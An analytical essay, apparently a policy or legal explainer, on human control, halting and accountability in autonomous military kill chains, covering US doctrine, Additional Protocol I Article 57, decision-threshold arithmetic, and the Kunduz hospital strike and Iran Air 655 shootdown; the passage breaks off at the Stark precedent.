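# Halting, error and accountability in autonomous military decision chains

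## Decision chains, errors and the right to halt

An autonomous decision chain is a series of linked steps, from finding a target to striking it, in which software passes its output to the next step without a fresh human decision each time. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, often with fairly simple rule-based software. More recently, software has come to do some of the work at nearly every step, and one program's output can start the next. The subject reached a wider public in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) fell out over, among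 other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

When such a chain goes wrong, people tend to ask who could have stopped it, how quickly, and who answered for it. They also ask whether the people in charge had treated a wrong engagement or a missed threat as the worse mistake. A wrong engagement is an attack on a person or object that nobody should have attacked, and a missed threat is a failure to engage a real threat or lawful target in time. These questions make little sense without some idea of what the steps are and where a person can still intervene.

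### The kill chain in one strike

Militaries call the steps of an attack a kill chain, and the US version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" joined the list later.

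In *It's About Time*, Benitez (2017) gives the timings of an air strike during the US invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber received new orders to strike there at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater.

The Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) describes the inputs and outputs of each step, and the Baghdad strike illustrates them reasonably well. The sighting belongs to the *find* step. At that point staff have only an "emerging target", which they may pursue at once, pass to slower planning, keep watching, or discard. In the *fix* step, staff direct sensors at the spot to confirm the target's identity and exact location, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the *track* step, they keep it under observation. If the sensors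 lose the target, staff probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.

*Target* is the slow step. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when and how force may be used), estimate the harm to the surroundings, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In *engage*, the order goes out to the crew, who must receive and understand it. Controllers continue identification throughout the engagement, checking for any change that might affect the decision. *Assess* is the first look at what the weapon hit and what damage it did. In Baghdad, the crater showed that the bombs had landed but not who was under them, and US troops captured Saddam Hussein alive that December.

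About four-fifths of that hour passed before the bomber changed course. Software can shorten this period the most, and it is also when an officer with doubts has the best chance of stopping a strike. The Department of Defense already describes a shortened version without AI. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it may complete *find* and *fix* almost at once, with a much shorter approval process afterwards.

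Militaries now use software both before and after a weapon is fired. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in service. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying in a linked chain, because a fault in a *find* tool may only become visible several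 steps later, to people who had no part in building it.

Many of these tools are decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Others are meant to do more than propose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites Scale AI, which promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", with software agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear where such agents would fall under US policy, which classifies weapon systems. A decision chain may be heavily automated before it reaches a weapon.

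### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's consent before it engages. With a human on the loop, it engages by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it engages by itself and nobody can intervene.

US policy uses different names. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These definitions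 may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, though no revised text had appeared in the news by early October.

Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. These pairings don't hold exactly for a few actual weapons.

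The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range, is easy to classify. Horowitz explained to Schneider that when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. In that mode the gun selects and engages targets while a sailor supervises, so it fits the matching terms in both vocabularies, "human on the loop" and "operator-supervised autonomous weapon."

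A radar-homing missile is harder to classify. A pilot who believes there is a hostile radar ahead launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz stresses that there is no human supervision or control of any kind after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. In everyday language, the human is then out of the loop. But the directive counts "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected when it switches on. Just Security considers the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably autonomous under the same policy. The two weapons do much the same thing on arrival, but they differ in whether a person had a particular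 radar in mind beforehand.

Some weapons could do more than their users allow. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets and, by some accounts, complete a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. A weapon suited to supervised autonomy is therefore reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The opposite may have happened in Libya with the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator is meant to perform its strike missions in full, but a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as an autonomous weapon, which STM disputes.

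The US category is based on who chose the target, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone can still stop the attack. A sailor can switch off a Phalanx, which is an autonomous weapon, but a pilot cannot call back a radar-homing missile, even though it is not classed as autonomous.

### What a halt requires

Asking directly about the right to halt is more useful. This right consists of the authority to stop a decision chain and the information, technical means and time to use that authority. If any one is missing, the other three have very little value.

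Organisations find authority the easiest part to write down. Someone must be entitled to order a halt, and others must be obliged to obey. For urgent targets, US targeting doctrine favours giving engagement authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct line to the crew, which at least keeps authority, information and the means to act together.

Information is harder, partly because it becomes outdated. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. A particular formation counts as a "specific target group" under US policy, so the commander has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single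 tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, nor is it clear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the hunt broke the law. This is a problem for the right to halt because the drones are now acting in a situation the commander did not approve, and nobody has a reason to call a halt unless somebody can see the change.

Stopping a weapon requires a working control and a working connection. An order to stop, like an order to fire, must be transmitted, received and understood. With some weapons, the operator's ability to stop them ends at a definite point. On earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives onto a target), operators largely piloted the weapon themselves and gave up control only at the final dive. Other weapons lose the connection through jamming, and what happens next depends on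 the response programmed in for that case, known as lost-link behaviour.

Time can be put as an inequality. A halt works only if

detection time + decision time + transmission time < time remaining

where the remaining time runs to the last moment at which stopping would still change the outcome.

Suppose that a ship's radar first picks up an object at 25 km, approaching at 300 metres per second. Dividing 25,000 by 300 gives about 83 seconds until it arrives. If the ship's gun, in automatic mode, opens fire at 1.5 km, the crew have about 78 seconds in which to veto the shot. Let them need 20 seconds to notice and classify the object, 30 to decide and 5 to pass the order, 55 in all, and the veto arrives in time. Now let the same object appear at 12 km, perhaps because it flies low. The gun opens fire after 35 seconds. The crew, their training and their formal authority are all exactly as before,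 but they are 20 seconds too slow and the halt right exists only on paper. (The gun's reach and the crew's times are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

If the crew doesn't respond before time runs out, a weapon that requires their consent holds fire, while one that fires unless they veto it will shoot. With a gun in automatic mode, the last careful human decision may well be to switch that mode on, and that decision covers every object that later meets the criteria, including ones nobody has seen yet. The choice of default therefore matters a good deal, and it depends on whether the designers and commanders were more afraid of firing by mistake or of failing to fire when they should.

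### The engagement threshold

A short piece of decision theory makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong engagement and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Whoever engages is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of engaging is (1 − *p*)*W*. Whoever holds fire is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pM*. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

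(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

For a warship that may be under missile attack, *W* might be 10 and *M* 200, because a wasted shot at a decoy is a small loss and a hit on the ship is a very large one. The threshold is then 10/210, or about 4.8%. For a planned strike on a building, *W* might be 100 and *M* 5, because a mistake may kill the families inside, whereas a postponed strike can usually go ahead another day. The threshold is then 100/105, or about 95%. These figures are illustrative, and only the ratio of *W* to *M* affects the threshold.

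By this reckoning, the ship's crew should fire at *p* = 10%, because engaging has an expected loss of 9 and holding fire has one of 20, even though nine out of ten such engagements would be wrong. At *p* = 90%, the planners of the building strike are probably right about the building, but they should still hold back, because the expected loss is 10 if they strike and 4.5 if they don't. A wrong engagement therefore does not by itself show that a system malfunctioned. The system may have done exactly what its threshold implied, in which case the person to question is whoever set the threshold.

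The threshold also depends on the situation, not just the weapon. If the same ship is beneath a civilian air route, the approaching object might be an airliner, so *W* must be higher than 10. With *W* at 1,000 and *M* still at 200, the threshold rises to 83%. A crew that keeps its open-ocean settings in such waters is using too low a threshold, whether or not anyone ever wrote it down.

US doctrine describes the same trade-off in words. For time-sensitive targets, commanders are to balance the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not engaging. They may accept a higher risk to civilians when attacking an enemy's weapons of mass destruction in a major campaign, while a limited operation may call for slower, more detailed coordination. The directive on autonomy states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting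 the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging.

The law of war imposes duties towards civilians that a commander must meet however large *M* is, so it does not reduce to this sum. The formula also leaves out the option to wait and look again, which is often the best one where time allows, and it treats *p* as known. The people who estimate the harms usually stand to suffer only one of them, because a crew risks its own lives by not firing at a real missile but other people's lives by firing at an airliner.

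### How errors accumulate

The chain itself produces the probability *p*, so *p* is only as reliable as the steps behind it. Suppose a chain has five steps, each correct 98% of the time, with independent errors that no later step corrects. The whole chain is then correct with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Out of 1,000 results, about 96 contain a flaw, compared with 20 for a single step. For the whole chain to be correct 98% of the time, each step would have to be correct about 99.6% of the time. A manufacturer can therefore report excellent test results for every component without telling the buyer much about the chain.

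Multiplying in this way is valid only if the errors are independent, and in practice they often have a common cause, such as a bad map, a shared database or the same smoke in front of every camera. In a simple sequence, a common cause reduces the number of flawed results. If all five steps fail on the same occasions, 20 results in 1,000 are flawed instead of 96.

Shared errors do damage where one part of the chain is supposed to check another. If three sources are each wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 8 cases out of a million. If their errors have the same cause, all three will be wrong together in 20,000 cases out of a million. Anyone who then treats their agreement as three separate confirmations underestimates the chance that all three are wrong by a factor of 2,500.

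Shared sensor errors affect whether a strike meets its confidence threshold. If 100 of 1,000 buildings are hostile and a sensor is right 98% of the time about either kind, it will flag 98 hostile buildings and 18 harmless ones. A flagged building is then hostile with a probability of about 84%, which is below the 95% threshold for the planned strike, so the planners should hold. If three independent sensors all flagged the same building, the probability would rise above 99.9%. If the three sensors always err together, it stays at about 84%, but the planners' display still shows three confirmations, and the strike goes ahead.

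People can produce the same false agreement without any software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had the authority and the radios to stop the attack, but none of the reports he received disagreed. The sources were probably not independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in tend to see the enemy in whatever moves, though this is an inference from his account and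 not something he establishes.

Ramos thinks that software which fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. This is plausible only if the software also had information his other sources lacked, such as the positions of friendly troops, because his existing inputs did not contradict each other. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground, and he does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. The argument about clutter is reasonable, but even when an aircraft is easy to detect in an uncluttered sky, it can still be hard to tell whose it is.

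A human reviewer at the end of the chain who independently catches half of all flaws would cut 96 flawed results to 48. A reviewer who sees only what the software displays will catch far fewer, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces the number caught further. After his conversation with Horowitz, Schneider summed up the main danger as generals who trust their dashboards too much, more so than killer drones.

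### Where stopping is the safe state

Engineers of civilian machines can usually avoid the dilemma of where to set the threshold for halting, because stopping is the safe state. A factory robot that halts needlessly interrupts production, but one that fails to halt may crush a hand, so the sensible rule is to stop whenever in doubt. There are exceptions, such as an aircraft's engines in flight, but the rule holds widely enough for legislators to build on it. A planned strike on a building resembles the robot in this respect, but a ship's defence against a missile does not, because the missile keeps coming if the ship's gun stops.

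The European Union's AI Act turns the civilian rule into law. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including certain uses in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, to enable the people who oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. The stop requirement does not yet apply to civilian systems either. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

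## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The AI Act's stop button requirement does not apply to armed forces, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, does. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The diplomats who negotiated the article assumed that people would make these decisions. Governments and lawyers now disagree about whether a person must be able to stop each attack or whether limits set before launch are enough.

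### Article 57 clause by clause

Article 57 puts three principles into practice. Under distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not attack even a lawful target if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires them to verify their targets and take practical steps to spare civilians.

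Paragraph 1 requires constant care for civilians in all military operations, including troop movements and supply runs. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft, which should not crash into civilian buildings when it loses contact with its operator.

Paragraph 2(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. The duty to verify is also relevant to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to Jensen, Switzerland objected at the negotiating conference that the wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belong to their superiors, and several other delegations had similar worries.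 Most still wanted a single rule for everybody, because a junior officer in close combat may have to make very serious decisions about civilians.

Paragraph 2(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, such as a hospital, or if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. Unlike 2(a), it does not name the people who must act, so it is reasonable to apply it to anyone with the power to stop the attack, including the crew. The aid organisation Diakonia explains that attackers must take account of changes on the ground as well as earlier estimates.

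The duty applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but it is less clear to whom the problem must be apparent. A pilot who sees children run into the target area clearly has to break off the attack. If a drone's camera records the same children while nobody is watching, the duty has no effect unless the designers have built the drone to break off the attack itself.

The remaining clauses require attackers to give effective warnings where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Paragraph 4 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, applies the usual feasibility standard to attacks from the sea or air against objectives on land.

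### Treaty and custom

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by Protocol I, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a formal role in promoting the law of war. A few more have joined since. Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not.

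States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC holds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Its 2005 study of customary law includes the duty to cancel in slightly softer words, requiring each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Jensen, who disagrees with the ICRC about machines, also treats Article 57(2) as a statement of customary law. The core duty is therefore fairly secure even for states that never joined the treaty, though they dispute some of its details.

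### Doubt, feasibility and the reasonable commander

The rule for cases of doubt is disputed. Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one, and Article 52 sets the same rule for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The US Department of Defense long denied that customary law contained any such presumption, including in its 2015 Law of War Manual. It revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

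Neither the treaty nor the manual sets a numerical threshold for doubt. If any doubt counted, nobody could carry out a strike at 95% confidence. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Britain therefore lets the harm from a missed threat affect how much doubt is tolerable when setting the engagement threshold. Under the presumption, an attacker who knows nothing about a person still may not shoot.

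Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A ship's crew with 30 seconds left may have to rely on radar and a radio challenge, whereas planners with a week should consult maps, surveillance footage and lists of protected sites. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the required care also grows with the danger to civilians. The case is harder when an armed force has no time for checks because it built its decision chain to run faster than anyone can check it. It would be odd if an attacker could escape the duty to take precautions by designing a system that makes them unfeasible, and the duty to choose suitable means of attack is a good reason to think that it cannot.

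Courts judge attackers on what they could know at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a stricter test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Under this test, an honest mistake does not excuse an officer who had a list of hospitals but did not check it.

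### Must a person be able to stop each attack?

The ICRC interprets these duties as falling on people. In statements that Jensen quotes, it argues that those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make judgements specific to the context, and that any AI system used in an attack must leave them able to do so. It also argues on ethical grounds for a direct and close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon eventually does. Its proposals for a new treaty combine supervision and the ability to intervene with limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack. It does not, however, demand that a person control the weapon at every moment.

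Germany and Greece hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, but the United States disagrees. Paul Ney, then the Department of Defense's top lawyer, argued in 2019 that enhancing human control is not in itself a purpose of existing treaties. In his view, control is worth having only where it helps to distinguish targets, keep harm proportionate and take precautions, and autonomous functions may do these things better. Britain prefers to rely on safeguards at every stage from a weapon's design to its use, and says direct human involvement in every action is not always practical or desirable.

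Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it. He borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot in bad weather bombs a target he cannot see and whose intelligence he has not reviewed. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had checked the target beforehand. The pilot's judgement adds little, because control is spread across the organisation. The example describes modern air war fairly, but it supports the ICRC about as well as it supports Jensen, because people made every judgement in it.

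He also concedes that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on evidence that they receive from outside or gather themselves. Even on his reading, therefore, limits set before launch are not sufficient, except for attacks that nobody can recall once they are under way, such as missile or artillery fire. Horowitz and his co-author Paul Scharre trace this exception back to the catapult.

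The scope of the exception depends on what counts as the launch. An artillery shell usually lands within a minute or two, but the Harpy NG, the most advanced version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. If take-off counts as the launch, the duty to cancel ends at take-off. If the launch is the moment the drone dives at a particular radar, a person or a machine must keep checking until then whether to cancel the attack.

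A simple calculation illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose that civilians come within the blast area of a target at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

This is about 0.1% for a shell in flight for 36 seconds, about 5% for a drone limited to 30 minutes, and 59% for one that searches for nine hours. The rate of arrival is an assumption, and it would be much lower on the open sea than in a town. Limits on area and duration can therefore prevent most of the harm that a human veto would prevent, if the limits are tight and the area is nearly empty. They prevent very little of it when a weapon operates over a city for an afternoon, and they cannot correct a target that was wrong from the start.

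The duty also gives attackers an incentive to use weapons without a return link, because a mistake never "becomes apparent" to an attacker who cannot learn of it, and the duty might then seem not to apply. The choice-of-means rule closes most of this loophole. A commander who has a similar weapon with a working link but uses the one without it has probably failed to take a feasible precaution before the attack begins.

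### The Kunduz hospital, 3 October 2015

The US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is one of the most thoroughly documented failures to stop an attack, although it involved no autonomous weapon. US special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city from the Taliban. The duty to cancel came from customary law, because the conflict was not between states and the United States had not joined Protocol I. The crew of an AC-130 gunship aircraft supporting the troops was meant to attack an Afghan intelligence service compound that the Americans believed the Taliban held. The crew instead fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital about 400 metres away.

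MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several US headquarters in the preceding days, and the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the crew took off 69 minutes early, without a mission briefing or charts of protected sites. The air headquarters emailed the hospital's location at 18:47, but the aircraft's data link then failed, the email never arrived, and nobody checked whether it had.

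When the crew first entered the coordinates of the intelligence compound, the camera pointed at an open field, because the aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground and its sensors were less accurate from there. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital, 300 metres from the field. Later, from overhead, the sensor operator entered the same coordinates again and saw a different building, which looked like a prison and was the correct target. He asked the others to make sure before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", but never told the air controller on the ground that the coordinates now pointed somewhere else. Instead, the navigator asked for a description of the target, and the controller described an arched gate on the north side, which fitted the hospital better.

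Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see either compound. When the navigator reported nine men walking about, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile, which reversed the presumption of civilian status. In 68 minutes of watching, the crew saw no hostile act. They could also see that the Afghan convoy they were meant to protect was about 9 km from its objective and not under fire. The last half-hour went like this:

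| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The controller passes on the ground commander's request to attack. |
| 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to the air headquarters, where nobody reads them back or plots them. |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire. |
| 02:19 | MSF's country representative telephones an officer at the special operations headquarters. |
| About 02:30 | The operations centre there questions the crew about its target but does not order a halt. |
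| 02:33 | The officer, who has rung MSF back to confirm the location, tells the operations centre that the aircraft is hitting the hospital. |
| 02:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital. |
| 02:38 | The controller radios the order to cease fire. |

The first call, at 02:19, came early enough to stop most of the attack. The gunship fired 211 rounds, and at an even rate about 130 of them would have come after the call. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that, because of the fighting around the city, it was unclear at first who was hitting the hospital. The special operations headquarters also did not know where its gunship was shooting. It had lost the aircraft's video and believed that the Afghan objective was a prison in the south of the city. Its staff finally asked the crew whether there had been any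 effects on the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew, who did not know that they were firing on a hospital, replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building, which was the trauma center.

The headquarters tried to establish the facts before it intervened, while the gun kept firing. It should have suspended the attack first, since Article 57 allows an attacker to suspend as well as cancel. Suspending an attack requires much less certainty, and here it carried almost no military risk because no friendly troops were in danger from the building and the gunship could have resumed fire a few minutes later. Once the headquarters was sure, the order still had to travel by telephone to the ground commander and then through his controller. U.S. Central Command credits the commander with halting the strike at about 02:38. In the investigators' more detailed chronology,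 the order came a minute after the last round and prevented only one shot, from a round left in an overheated gun, which the crew fired into an open field instead.

MSF said the attack on the Kunduz hospital lasted about an hour, and the UN mission in Afghanistan reported that firing continued for 30 minutes after the first warning. In *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), Meinie Nicolai of MSF calls it "incomprehensible" that the military did not call off the attack. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, while MSF's *Initial reaction from Médecins Sans Frontières to public release* (2016) gives 42, including 14 of its staff.

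The investigators found that neither the ground commander nor the aircraft commander had exercised distinction, and that both had the duty and the means to know that the compound was protected. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, announced that 16 service members had been disciplined (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). Senior commanders removed one officer from command, ordered five people out of Afghanistan, issued reprimands, and required counselling and retraining. They chose administrative measures because they considered the errors unintentional and the equipment failures mitigating. The US commander in Afghanistan accepted that some personnel had broken the law of war, but he did not consider this a war crime. US Central Command says that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The UN mission thought that the strike might be a war crime.

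### Who answers for a failure to stop

Under Article 91 of the protocol and customary law, a state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of the law of war and may owe compensation. A claimant generally does not have to prove that an individual intended harm, so a government cannot escape responsibility by showing that software chose the target. This responsibility is hard to enforce because immunity usually blocks damages claims in national courts, as it did for families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

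Criminal liability is much narrower. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused attacked civilians intentionally, or launched an attack knowing that the harm would be excessive. Some international judges have accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. An officer who should have ordered a halt but was merely too slow has probably put his country in breach of the law without committing a war crime.

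Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software has no criminal intent, so a commander cannot be guilty under the doctrine of failing to prevent what it does. Prosecutors would have to charge him over his own decision to use it.

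The philosopher Robert Sparrow builds a wider argument on this difficulty in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He claims that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the machine's limits and it then learned to act in ways they could not predict. Blaming the commander is unfair because he could not control the machine's choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can be held responsible, it is wrong to use such weapons. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that interactions between the parts of a complex system can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, which makes blame even harder to assign.

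The most direct reply is that a commander who uses a weapon he cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk. This works well for present weapons, whose failure rates users can at least estimate, but less well for the fully independent machine Sparrow had in mind. Jensen replies that Article 57 leaves no gap because it covers everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, at every level of command. But having a duty under Article 57 does not show that a person had the intent or knowledge that a criminal court requires. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such weapons to bridges. Society sets a tolerable failure rate, blames engineers or users whose failures exceed it, and accepts that some deaths within it are nobody's fault. But unlike the society in this analogy, the people who bear the risk of a bombing had no part in setting the rate.

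Kunduz weakens Sparrow's argument in one respect. People made all the decisions and there were still no criminal trials, so wrongful deaths can occur without anyone being found guilty even when machines decide nothing. The military instead used administrative accountability, which the legal scholar Laura Dickinson recommends for autonomous weapons because it does not depend on intent. Investigators could apply it because they had recordings of who said what to whom. If software replaced the navigator and the controller, investigators would need logs of similar quality and a named person for each decision about settings.

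### Against whose error rate?

Jensen proposes that the legal standard for machines should be the best possible application of the law, even if this is better than any human could achieve. The law has never demanded perfection of soldiers, who are allowed reasonable mistakes. Demanding it of machines would rule out a weapon that errs once in a thousand attacks in favour of soldiers who err once in fifty.

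Comparing machines with soldiers is fairer, but it requires figures that are hard to obtain. US forces had directed 22 other air strikes around Kunduz between 29 September and the evening of 2 October 2015. Counting the hospital strike as one error in 23 would give a rate of about 4%, but this is unreliable because the sample is tiny and other mistakes may never have come to light. The total number of errors matters as well as the rate. If soldiers are wrong in 4% of 100 strikes, they make four wrong engagements, while a machine that is wrong half as often but makes 400 strikes possible makes eight.

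Ramos, whose Rangers fired on the wrong location in 2009, defends human judgement in close combat by pointing to how soldiers interpret a scene. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use intent, context and behaviour to infer which, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and he does not think more data or computing power will solve this. His own mistake counts against this argument, because human judgement did not prevent it. If human judgement protects civilians better, it should lead to fewer wrong engagements under the same conditions, and militaries could test for this.

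Article 57 applies to each attack and depends on what was feasible, so neither benchmark is decisive. If tests showed that a machine identified targets more reliably in a certain setting, a commander who had one available might be obliged to use it. He would also be obliged to have a person check its output wherever that was practicable and would catch further mistakes. He would have to suspend an attack after a credible report that it was hitting a hospital, even if the machine's average error rate was low.

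## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. They had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. They had about seven minutes between detecting the aircraft over southern Iran and deciding to shoot it down, even less time than the headquarters at Kunduz had.

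The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the aircraft climbing throughout. Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers that track many objects at once and display them to the crew. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared its tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of his findings and his superiors' comments.

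### The Stark precedent

US warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew did not fire back. The Navy reprimanded the captain, who retired.

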